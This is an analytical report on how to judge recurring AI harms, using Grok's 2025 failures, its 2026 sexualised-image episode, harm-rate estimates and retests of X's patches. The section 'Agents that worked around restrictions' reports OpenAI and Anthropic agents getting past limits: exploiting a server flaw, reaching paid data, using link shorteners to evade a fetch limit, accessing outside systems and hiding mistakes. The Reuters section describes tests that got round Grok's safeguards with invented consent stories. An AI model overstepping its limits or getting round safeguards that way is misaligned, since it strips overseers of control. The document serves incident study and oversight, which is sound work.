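Outsiders can investigate the first two or three rows by testing the products. Investigating the last two requires company records. Public complaints won't fill the gap, because they will mostly be about bad images and rarely about the decision to launch the tool. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios based on real incidents. Participants easily recognised faults visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that came from earlier choices about design and release.

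The Arkansas case shows how long a shared cause can stay hidden when officials handle complaints one at a time. People whose health had not changed complained after losing many hours of care. The state agency and the software's supplier found the error only when a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the calculation wrong for more than 19 per cent of the people it covered. Sorting the complaints by diagnosis might have revealed the pattern much sooner.

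The but-for question has two weaknesses. It often picks out several causes, since a harmful picture may need a willing user, a compliant model and a missing filter. It can also miss a cause that has a backup. If a model's training and its written instructions would each be enough to make it comply, it will still comply when the instructions are deleted, and an assessor may wrongly conclude that they played no part. The assessor can deal with the second problem by removing causes in pairs as well as one at a time.

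Some accident researchers would object to searching for a removable cause. Popchanovska and colleagues summarise the work of Erik Hollnagel, who argues that accidents can emerge from ordinary variation in several activities even when no single part fails. Nancy Leveson's approach is more useful to a regulator. She treats safety as control, in which managers constrain operations and operators constrain the technology, and an investigator looks for the constraint that was missing or unenforced. Where several causes were all necessary, an assessor can ask which of them the company had the power and the duty to control. This usually shifts attention away from the user's motives, although it doesn't show that the user was blameless.

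### Grok's failures of May and July 2025

Grok had failed in public at least twice in the year before the image episode, and xAI explained both failures. On 14 May 2025 its account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about baseball or the streaming service HBO. Experts and a South African court have rejected the claim that such a genocide is happening. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the topic, because chatbots normally vary their answers and these kept making nearly identical points (Newsday, 2025). Her reasoning shows how an outsider can infer a shared cause without seeing any logs.

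xAI confirmed the next day that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message. The company called the change unauthorised and said that the employee had got round its review process. The replies started suddenly and stopped once xAI restored the old prompt, so the evidence fits a special cause. But xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. A co-founder then blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. After the May episode xAI promised to publish its prompts and stop staff from changing them without review, and The Decoder reported that it would also set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

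Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. It also repeated a neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from American lawmakers (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI traced the posts to an update that was live for 16 hours from the night of 7 July. The instructions it blamed, quoted in Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines made Grok go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused.

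xAI called the July episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, and attributed it to the prompt, not the underlying model. Musk's account was different. On 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had already said that a fix would probably require retraining, in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

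Both explanations may be partly right. The update explains the timing, and the training may explain what Grok produced when told to match an extremist's tone. xAI could distinguish the two by giving the July instructions to a different model and by testing Grok on the same threads without those instructions. If the other model still refused to praise Hitler, the instructions alone would not explain Grok's responses.

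An expert interviewed for Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) called such failures a chronic problem with chatbots based on machine learning. In 2016, users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release. The comparison is fair, but a weakness common to all chatbots can't explain why Grok failed on those dates.

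Changes to Grok's instructions could reach millions of people before anyone had checked their effects. This is a better candidate for the shared cause of the three episodes in 2025 than rogue employees, because xAI described July's change as a system update and didn't call it unauthorised. In Deming's terms, each change was a special cause, and the xAI process that repeatedly allowed such changes was a common cause. The reviews xAI promised might not have been enough, because a reviewer could easily approve a line telling a chatbot to be engaging and would discover the problem only by testing the new prompt on offensive threads. Without xAI's records of what it tested, the shared cause remains a well-supported suspicion.

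### What the image episode has in common with them

Under the database's rules, the images of December and January would count as related incidents, not as variants of either earlier failure. Grok's account was involved each time, but the harm and the apparent mechanism differed. In May the chatbot raised the subject unprompted, in July it followed the tone of users' posts, and in the image episode it carried out explicit requests. An unauthorised or overlooked prompt change also cannot explain the images without further evidence, because X offered the picture editor to its users as a feature.

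The incidents do share one condition, which is that Grok's account published its output on X without a person checking it first. If xAI had held replies for review, most of the public posts of May and July and most of the public images would not have appeared, though a chatbot meant to answer in seconds would have been far less useful. But automatic publication doesn't explain why the system produced the material. xAI's response in July separated the two problems by freezing the account on X while people could still talk to Grok privately.

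A broader explanation is that xAI releases changes and features without enough testing. This would cover everything from the February censorship to the images, but almost any failure can be blamed on too little testing after the fact. To check this explanation, an assessor would have to specify what adequate testing would have included, such as a few dozen requests to undress people in ordinary photographs, and then ask xAI whether anyone had tried them before launch. If testers had tried them and managers had released the editor anyway, the cause would be a decision about acceptable risk, and more testing would not have helped.

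### Agents that worked around restrictions

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. These incidents are similar in how the agents behaved. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) described an earlier batch of six, which included cases of models hiding their mistakes and breaking rules.

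Anthropic described its own cases on 9 October. In most of them, its model, Claude, had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the cases into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

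Two companies' models may behave alike because training agents to finish tasks also teaches them to treat obstacles as part of the task, or because of the settings in which the companies ran them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests earlier in the year. The company said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Without that connection, the outside systems would have been safe, whatever the models had learned. After the later cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a sensible precaution but would not remove any tendency the models learned in training.

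The categories may also make the cases look more alike than they are. A model that shortens a link may be avoiding a clumsy limit on a harmless page, while one that runs commands on someone else's server has committed a much clearer violation. Both are accurately described as "working around a restriction", but that label doesn't explain why the agents did it. To find a shared cause, a developer could give the same model similar obstacles in several unconnected test environments, then repeat the trials with a version from before its training on long tasks. If the behaviour appeared across environments but was rare in the earlier version, training would be the likely cause. If it appeared in only one environment, the developer should check the permissions there.

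Grouping incidents by behaviour can also give companies a reason to disclose less. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki forum, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Another similar case may add little for readers who only want to know what agents can do, but an assessor needs it, because only a record of repeated cases can show whether the behaviour continued after a fix. OpenAI could have reported the episode in a line or two as a numbered variant.

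### Blaming the user or the design

The best argument for treating repeated misuse as isolated is that determined people misuse every general tool. Much of the support for it comes from Hoffmann, who argues that developers can't anticipate every harmful use and that their models usually lack the context to recognise a malicious purpose. A safeguard that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop some honest emails too, and one against malware may make it worse at writing ordinary code. Hoffmann concludes that, with current methods, a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful. If so, some misuse will always occur, and its recurrence doesn't prove that the developer made a mistake, so the blame belongs with the people who chose to do harm.

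That argument is strong for emails and code, where a harmful request can look exactly like an innocent one. It is weaker for a request to undress the person in a photograph, because the request itself contains most of the information needed to judge it. Refusing such requests would still block some innocent uses, such as a clothing shop that wants to show a consenting model in swimwear, because the software can't verify consent. But losing a few such edits does much less harm than making a chatbot useless for email.

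When a feature makes a foreseeable misuse easy, that ease is a property of the design. Road safety offers a close parallel. Drivers using driver-assistance systems are supposed to watch the road. Hoffmann describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated many crashes in which they didn't, and attributed their inattention at least partly to manufacturers' design choices. In many crashes, the car had handed control back less than a second before impact. The drivers were still at fault for looking away, but replacing them would not have prevented the next crash.

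An assessor can apply the same reasoning to AI by asking how much effort the misuse took. Hoffmann reports that criminals who use language models to write malware try dozens of prompting strategies to get past the safeguards. When a few skilled people have to work that hard, an assessor can reasonably treat their successes as isolated unless one of their methods starts to work for everybody. On X, users needed only a photograph and a few words to make a sexualised picture. The surge in images after Musk's post suggests that many people needed only to learn that the feature existed. An influx of unusually malicious users could also have caused the surge, and a count of images can't rule that out. An assessor would need account records, which could show whether a few heavy users made most of the sexualised pictures or thousands of people made one or two each.

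## Estimating how common the harm is

A list of reported cases rarely shows whether incidents with a shared cause happen ten times a year or ten thousand times a day. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, writes that reports of malicious AI use in the AI Incident Database have risen eightfold since 2022. Press attention and the number of people using AI also grew in those years, so the increase doesn't show whether the average use of AI became more or less dangerous.

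An assessor needs a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Exposure is the number of uses, requests or users for which the harm could have occurred.

In an invented example, an image editor receives 10 million requests in a month and produces 40 harmful pictures. The company then restricts the editor to paying customers, and the next month it receives 2 million requests and produces 10 harmful pictures. The company can truthfully announce that harmful pictures have fallen by three quarters, even though the rate has risen from 4 to 5 per million requests. The fall matters because fewer people were harmed, but it happened only because fewer people used the editor. If use returned to 10 million requests a month and the rate stayed at 5 per million, the editor would produce 50 harmful pictures a month.

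An estimate of how common the harm is can change more than fiftyfold depending on the denominator. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had restricted the tool. They confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made one. Those cases were about 0.075 per cent of all the conversations and 3 per cent of the analysable ones in which Grok produced an image. The users who made these requests were 4.2 per cent of everyone who asked for an image. The 3 per cent figure is the most useful for assessing a fault in the image editor, because it excludes conversations that didn't use the editor, such as questions about football.

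Even that figure doesn't measure how well Grok's safeguards worked. That would require dividing by the number of requests for sexualised pictures, including those Grok refused, but the researchers studied only conversations that ended in an image. Their 3 per cent could fall because Grok refused more often or because people stopped asking.

Companies hold the best exposure data. Fontana and colleagues asked X for access under the DSA's provision for researchers, but X declined. They then created ten accounts to retrieve Grok's latest replies at random times of day, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules.

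### How many sexualised images Grok made

The most widely quoted figures for Grok come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. Conger and colleagues date the sample from 29 December to 8 January, which is 11 days counting both ends, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the last day. The Center used an AI tool to help look for photorealistic images of sexual fluids, people in sexual positions or situations, and people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes.

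The Center classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised and judged that 101 of these probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table of these counts. Each sampled image represented about 231 on X, so the Center estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children, though these figures are more precise than the method can support.

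Sampling error hardly affects the larger total, which it could shift by about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the estimate of images of children, which is based on only 101 images in the sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes in sorting the images could matter more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site and a weak source, reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for the tool. F1 combines the share of flagged images that deserved the flag with the share of sexualised images that the tool found. With that score, the true total could be from about 2.7 to 3.3 million, depending on which kind of mistake was more common. The score is little help in assessing the 101 images, where it is often hard to judge whether someone looks 17 or 19. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data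 reveals scale of sexualised images*, a spokesperson for the Center said its sample was "manually reviewed", so people probably checked at least some of the tool's decisions.

The estimate of about 23,000 covers photorealistic, sexualised images that Grok posted on X in those 11 days and that appeared to show children. It includes images of children in bikinis but leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's own app. The Center did not look at users' requests, so it can't say how many images altered a photograph of a real child and how many Grok generated from text alone.

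Later accounts have made the estimate sound firmer than it is. The OECD monitor's entry, which carries an AI-generated summary, calls all 3 million images "non-consensual", although the Center had not assessed consent. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is the middle of a range, and "child sexual abuse material" is a term for illegal material, while the category counted includes swimwear. Many of the images may be illegal, but the Center's count doesn't show how many.

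Other researchers used different methods. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to describe the clothing and apparent age of the people in another 20,000 images. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted what Grok's account posted in a single day, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

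| Estimate | Material and dates | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised people of any age or sex | 65 per cent, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53 per cent, with no estimate of the total |
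| Genevieve Oh | One day of posts, 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February to 27 March | A user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made it | 3 per cent |

In the first three estimates, roughly half of Grok's images showed sexualised or scantily dressed people, and different definitions could explain much of the remaining gap. The estimates for children differ more. Bouchaud looked by hand through the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, compared with the Center's 101 in a sample of the same size. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. Bouchaud's images were mostly from before the surge and the categories weren't identical, so the two counts don't contradict each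 other, but the Center's estimate of 23,000 could be wrong by more than its sampling error.

Copying errors can be larger than any of these uncertainties. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour as the total for 24 hours, which understates the rate by a factor of 24.

The table's two rates, 65 per cent in January and 3 per cent by March, also measure different things, so they can't show that abuse fell. The Center counted any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person and have no data from before X's restrictions. Their 3 per cent is itself uncertain. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person reviewed them all and rejected more than 1,000. To see what the model had missed, the researchers checked only 100 of the conversations it had labelled harmless.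 If one in every hundred conversations labelled harmless was a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4 per cent.

### Small rates among very many people

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), so the estimate amounts to 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI accurately described such conversations as extremely rare, and critics of its mental health figures were also accurate when they pointed to the number of people behind the percentages.

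OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rate. Applying the old rate to that figure gives at least 1.35 million people. However, OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, so the 1.2 million figure is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. It may have helped some of these users. To learn whether ChatGPT makes such thoughts more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

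An assessor would treat these conversations as the exposure and replies that make things worse as the incidents. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the share of replies falling short of its standards by an estimated 65 per cent, but did not publish the share itself. It could have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such exchange a week, that would leave 42,000 poor replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. OpenAI also published results from a test of more than 1,000 conversations, in which the new model met the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous model. It chose those conversations because they were hard, so the new model's 9 per cent failure rate on the test isn't its failure rate in ordinary use.

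Rare events are also difficult to count. Suppose 1,500 in every million users are in crisis, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so over 40 per cent of its alarms will be false. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing the problem to testing for rare diseases. Even experts disagree about some conversations, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

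### Chance, clusters and copycats

The control-chart formula needs the number of requests, which outsiders rarely have. With only a count of incidents, an assessor can still work out how much variation to expect from chance. If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ a week, the probability of seeing exactly k of them in one week is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so a typical week differs from the average by about √λ.

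If a service averages 4 complaints a week, it will receive 8 or more about one week in 20, even if nothing has changed. A week with 12 or more should happen about once in 21 years, so an assessor who sees one has good reason to look for a cause. That reasoning is weaker when the assessor monitors many services. A regulator that monitors 200 services, each averaging 4 complaints a week, should expect about ten of them to receive 8 or more in any given week, and one to receive 12 or more every month or two.

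At its old rate of 4 harmful pictures per million requests, the invented image editor would produce 8 on average in 2 million requests, and it would produce 10 or more by chance over a quarter of the time. The ten cases are compatible with a true rate between about 2.4 and 9.2 per million. Neither the company nor a critic can therefore conclude from them whether the restriction made the editor safer or less safe.

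On social media, one incident often makes another more likely because people copy one another. The reasoning above assumes that this doesn't happen. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests, several of them under the same post. A count of images would treat those replies as separate events, although the later users could see the results of earlier requests.

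Repeat users also account for much of the harm. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 confirmed cases. Of these users, 170 had two or more cases each, and together they accounted for 56 per cent of the total. If the cases had been spread at random among the 19,998 people who asked Grok for images, about 55 people would have had two or more. The nine most active users averaged 34 cases each. Some of this concentration may arise because heavy users of Grok make more requests of every kind. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* also found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse in data from 7 January.

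These figures give some support to X's policy of suspending offenders. If X had removed each user in the study after a first confirmed case, and none had opened a new account, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45 per cent. The other 839 would still have happened, because each was a user's first case. Most of the 839 users appear only once, so a few determined abusers were probably not the whole problem.

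Because cases cluster, a surge beyond the Poisson range is also weaker evidence than it looks. It may come from a change in the product or from one viral post about a product that hasn't changed. An assessor can reduce the problem by counting users or threads instead of images and by checking whether cases continue after public attention fades. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout their 37 days, usually in a low single-digit percentage of image conversations. That persistence is better evidence of a continuing fault than the January peak. Epidemiologists have long studied events that spread from person to person, and Booth reports that Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech is helping to adapt disease surveillance methods to AI incidents.

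### Where a threshold could lie

Fontana and colleagues argue that even 3 per cent is enough to call the abuse a systemic risk. They point out that each picture is public and can seriously hurt the person in it, that the cases continued, and that the targets ranged from celebrities to private individuals. These are good reasons for concern, but they would apply equally at 1 per cent or 6 per cent, so a regulator can't use them to set a threshold.

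If regulators set a threshold only as a rate, they would be too lenient on large services. At a rate of one harmful reply a week for every 100,000 users, a service with a billion users would produce 10,000 harmful replies a week. But regulators also need to consider the rate, because a threshold based only on the number of victims would exclude a small "nudify" app that harms somebody almost every time anyone uses it.

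The threshold also has to depend on severity. If 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's answers gave the wrong opening hours for a shop, few regulators would care. About 0.5 per cent of the images in the Center's sample were sexualised pictures of apparent children, and no regulator could reasonably wait for that share to rise. In January, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) described topless images of girls on a dark web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok. Nobody knows how many such images exist, and the link to Grok rests on the users' word. But one confirmed case would justify an investigation, because it would prove that the safeguards could fail to block sexualised images of children. The investigator would need a failure rate to establish whether this happens regularly.

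Companies with very large services can fairly object that every fault looks systemic at their scale. In a service with a billion users, a failure that affects one user in a million each week still hurts 1,000 people a week, and no one can build a general-purpose system that never fails. If regulators counted only victims, they would punish a service for being popular and overlook a hundred small services that together did the same harm.

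Comparing a product with similar ones can show whether it is more dangerous or just larger. By Oh's count, The Star reports, the other top five websites for undressing images averaged 79 new ones an hour, against Grok's 6,700. But X has a vast audience, so this comparison doesn't answer the objection. The share of images that are sexualised is better evidence, because having more users doesn't in itself raise it. When roughly half of an image tool's public output shows people in minimal clothing, its popularity can't explain that. The objection is stronger against the 3 per cent found in February and March, because nobody has published a comparable figure for a rival. It is strongest against OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, which measures its users' distress and would be above zero for any chatbot.

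The other useful comparison is with what the same product would do if it had a safeguard that the company could feasibly add. The avoidable harm is then

exposure × (current rate − rate with the safeguard)

Suppose a service handles a billion requests and fails 5 times per million, and the best available safeguard would reduce that to 4. Then 1,000 of its 5,000 failures were avoidable. If the safeguard would instead reduce the rate to 0.5 per million, 4,500 were avoidable, and the operator is much more to blame even though the service is the same size.

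Grok's case gives a rough measure of how much of the harm was avoidable. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. X had therefore found a way to remove most of these images within two weeks, although retests would show what still got through. Some of the fall may have come from a change in users, since X had limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Subscribers had made 22 per cent of the images before then and virtually all of them afterwards. OpenAI's 65 per cent reduction similarly suggests that about two thirds of ChatGPT's substandard replies in these conversations were avoidable, by the company's own measure.

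A company can reply that a safeguard is easy to name once the harm has happened, and that every safeguard also blocks some legitimate requests. Both points are relevant to judging what was feasible. But having more users weakens the company's case, because a filter costs about as much to design for a billion users as for a million, so the larger service spends about a thousandth as much per user.

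## Testing whether a fix removes the fault or only the reported cases

Complaints may fall after a patch because the developer removed the fault, or only because it blocked the requests people had complained about. It takes time to tell which from complaints alone, because users need time to find other ways of asking and victims need time to find the new pictures. An assessor can find out sooner by retesting the patched system to see whether it still produces the harm, including in forms nobody had reported.

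### What each kind of patch leaves in place

The table lists the main kinds of patch, roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Patch | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked terms | The system rejects requests that contain listed words | Requests for the same thing in words that aren't on the list |
| Limit by payment | Fewer people can use the feature, and the company knows more about those who do | Everything the feature can do, for anyone who pays |
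| Limit by country | People in some countries lose the feature | Use from everywhere else, including on photographs of people in the blocked countries |
| Filter on requests | A separate check judges what the user wants before the system acts | Harmful output from requests that look innocent |
| Filter on outputs | A separate check examines the result before anyone sees it | The model's ability to make the picture in any product without the filter |
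| Changed instructions | The standing instructions tell the model to refuse | What the model learned in training, and products with other instructions |
| Further training | The model itself becomes less likely to comply | Situations unlike the training examples, and older versions still in use |
| Withdrawal of the feature | Nobody can use it | Other products with the same function, and pictures that people have already saved |

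An output filter can catch a harmful picture however the user worded the request. But a picture of someone in a bikini looks the same whether or not that person agreed to it, so the filter also needs information about whether the user started with a photograph of a real person. Combining several patches protects people better but makes it harder to tell which one worked.

### X's restrictions on Grok

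X's first measure came on Friday 9 January 2026, when Grok's account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". The company holds subscribers' card details, so in theory it could identify anyone who misused the tool. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert quoted in Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026), said that people can easily give false details, and that identifying an offender after the image is made does not limit the model. Ashley St Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, said that many of the accounts altering her photographs already belonged to verified users. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

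The payment limit could still have cut the number of Grok's images by more than three quarters, since subscribers had made under a quarter of them, if subscribers kept making images at the same rate. But it can't explain why the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had also fallen so sharply by 13 and 14 January, unless subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else.

X announced its next restrictions on 14 January, so most of that fall came before or on the day of the announcement. X may have added filters before announcing them, or users may have changed what they asked for as the scandal grew. To estimate how much each patch contributed to the fall, an assessor would need the date and hour X switched it on.

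On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers (quoted in Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). X also said that it now blocked all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it did not name the jurisdictions. This location-based block covered the Grok account and "Grok in X". Diciu points out in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that X did not say whether people could still make such pictures in the standalone app, Grok Imagine, and then post them on X.

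Officials mostly welcomed the restrictions. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, called them "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The European Commission said only that it would carefully assess whether the changes protected people in the EU.

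### What the retests found

Reporters at the Guardian tested the gap in X's wording. They uploaded photographs of real, fully clothed women to Grok Imagine and asked it to put them in bikinis. According to Diciu, it went further and made short videos of the women undressing, which the reporters could then share on X with no sign of moderation. Diciu does not say how many attempts they made, so the test shows that this could still happen but not how often. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* also reported that the new limits had not stopped the standalone app from generating explicit images.

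Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations on 19 January to see what users were making. It found that an "overwhelming" majority of the results depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers also found that users could avoid the restrictions on X by going to Grok's website or to Grok Imagine. The conversations are limited evidence about whether the patch worked, because Desmarais does not say how many involved a real person. X had promised to stop pictures of real people, so a nude picture of an invented adult would not break that promise.

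On the same date, AI Forensics was still finding material made with Grok Imagine showing people it suspected were minors, and reported it to French regulators. This finding is more worrying than the total, although it doesn't include a count.

Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image once, on 20 January. Grok refused and replied that xAI had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Neither one refusal nor a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is strong evidence that the patch worked.

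Reuters ran the most informative retest, which The Independent published. Six men and three women on the Reuters staff, in Britain and the United States, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They made up stories for Grok in which the person pictured had not agreed, was shy or had been abused. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

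Grok's compliance rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent, but Reuters could not establish whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the difference was random. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of 15 percentage points. The two rates also do not measure compliance in ordinary use, because the reporters wrote their prompts to find out what Grok would tolerate.

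Some of Grok's failures to comply may not have been due to safeguards. It produced no sexualised image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error message or made a picture of somebody else. An error message does not protect the person in the photograph if the user tries again and succeeds.

Reuters also found a clear improvement in Grok's public account, which was producing far fewer sexualised images. The account had spread these images to strangers, so the reduction probably spared many people public humiliation. It still produced some, as shown by the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March.

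The retests also help narrow down the cause. If the only fault had been the feature that let anyone edit a stranger's photograph in a public reply, restricting it should have ended the problem, but Grok Imagine still undressed people. The fault therefore lay at least partly in something the products shared, such as the model's training or a company decision about what to allow. Even if each product merely lacked its own filter, as X could argue, the same omission in several products would suggest a systematic fault in how the company released them.

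Reuters put identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images, so a safeguard against these requests was feasible in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in a later test, Gemini rejected one request but eventually generated a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. A model that refuses one set of prompts may therefore still comply with others.

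IBTimes UK also describes a Grok Imagine video on X that showed St Clair dancing in a bikini. The user may have made the video before the patch, so a report that it is still online months after the patch does not prove that the patch failed. An assessor would need the video's creation date to use it as evidence. The date matters much less to St Clair, because a patch to the generator does not remove material already in circulation.

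### Ofcom's behavioural audit

A regulator can keep testing a product for longer than the few days a newspaper might spend, and compare the results with what the company says. In February and March 2026, Ofcom examined X and "Grok on X" as part of an investigation under the Online Safety Act, the British law on the duties of online services. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), a page that the regulator updates as it plans new research, explains that its researchers would use accounts and devices managed by Ofcom, record how X's functions worked, and keep contact with other users to a minimum. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* dates the announcement to 17 February.

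This design doesn't depend on victims noticing a picture or on X granting access to data. But the notice doesn't specify the number of tests or what would count as a failure. The audit's stated scope also leaves out Grok's website and the standalone app, where the Guardian and AI Forensics had found the weakest safeguards. An audit of Grok on X could therefore find that the patch worked while people went on making the same pictures on the website or in the app.

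Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case summary last updated on 14 October, gives no results from the audit, but Ofcom promises a further update later in the year. The summary mentions a problem with X's age checks that let unverified accounts reach pornography under certain conditions. X changed the checks after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom says the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and it does not say whether the audit uncovered it.

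Ofcom studied X again in August, along with Instagram, Facebook and Telegram. Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) gives the study's purpose as strengthening the evidence for Ofcom's general priorities, so the study should not be counted as a second retest of Grok.

### Why training on reported cases may not carry over

Further training changes the model itself, so it seems to be a deeper repair than a filter. The developer shows the model examples of the desired responses and adjusts it until those responses become more likely. However, training may still leave the fault in place, because many different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose a developer trains an image editor to refuse a thousand requests to put women in bikinis. The model may learn not to sexualise real people, or it may learn only to refuse requests that mention swimwear, and either rule would give perfect results on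 the thousand examples.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training examples alone may not determine what a language model learns. They first trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave, and then gave them the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which spec they had read about.

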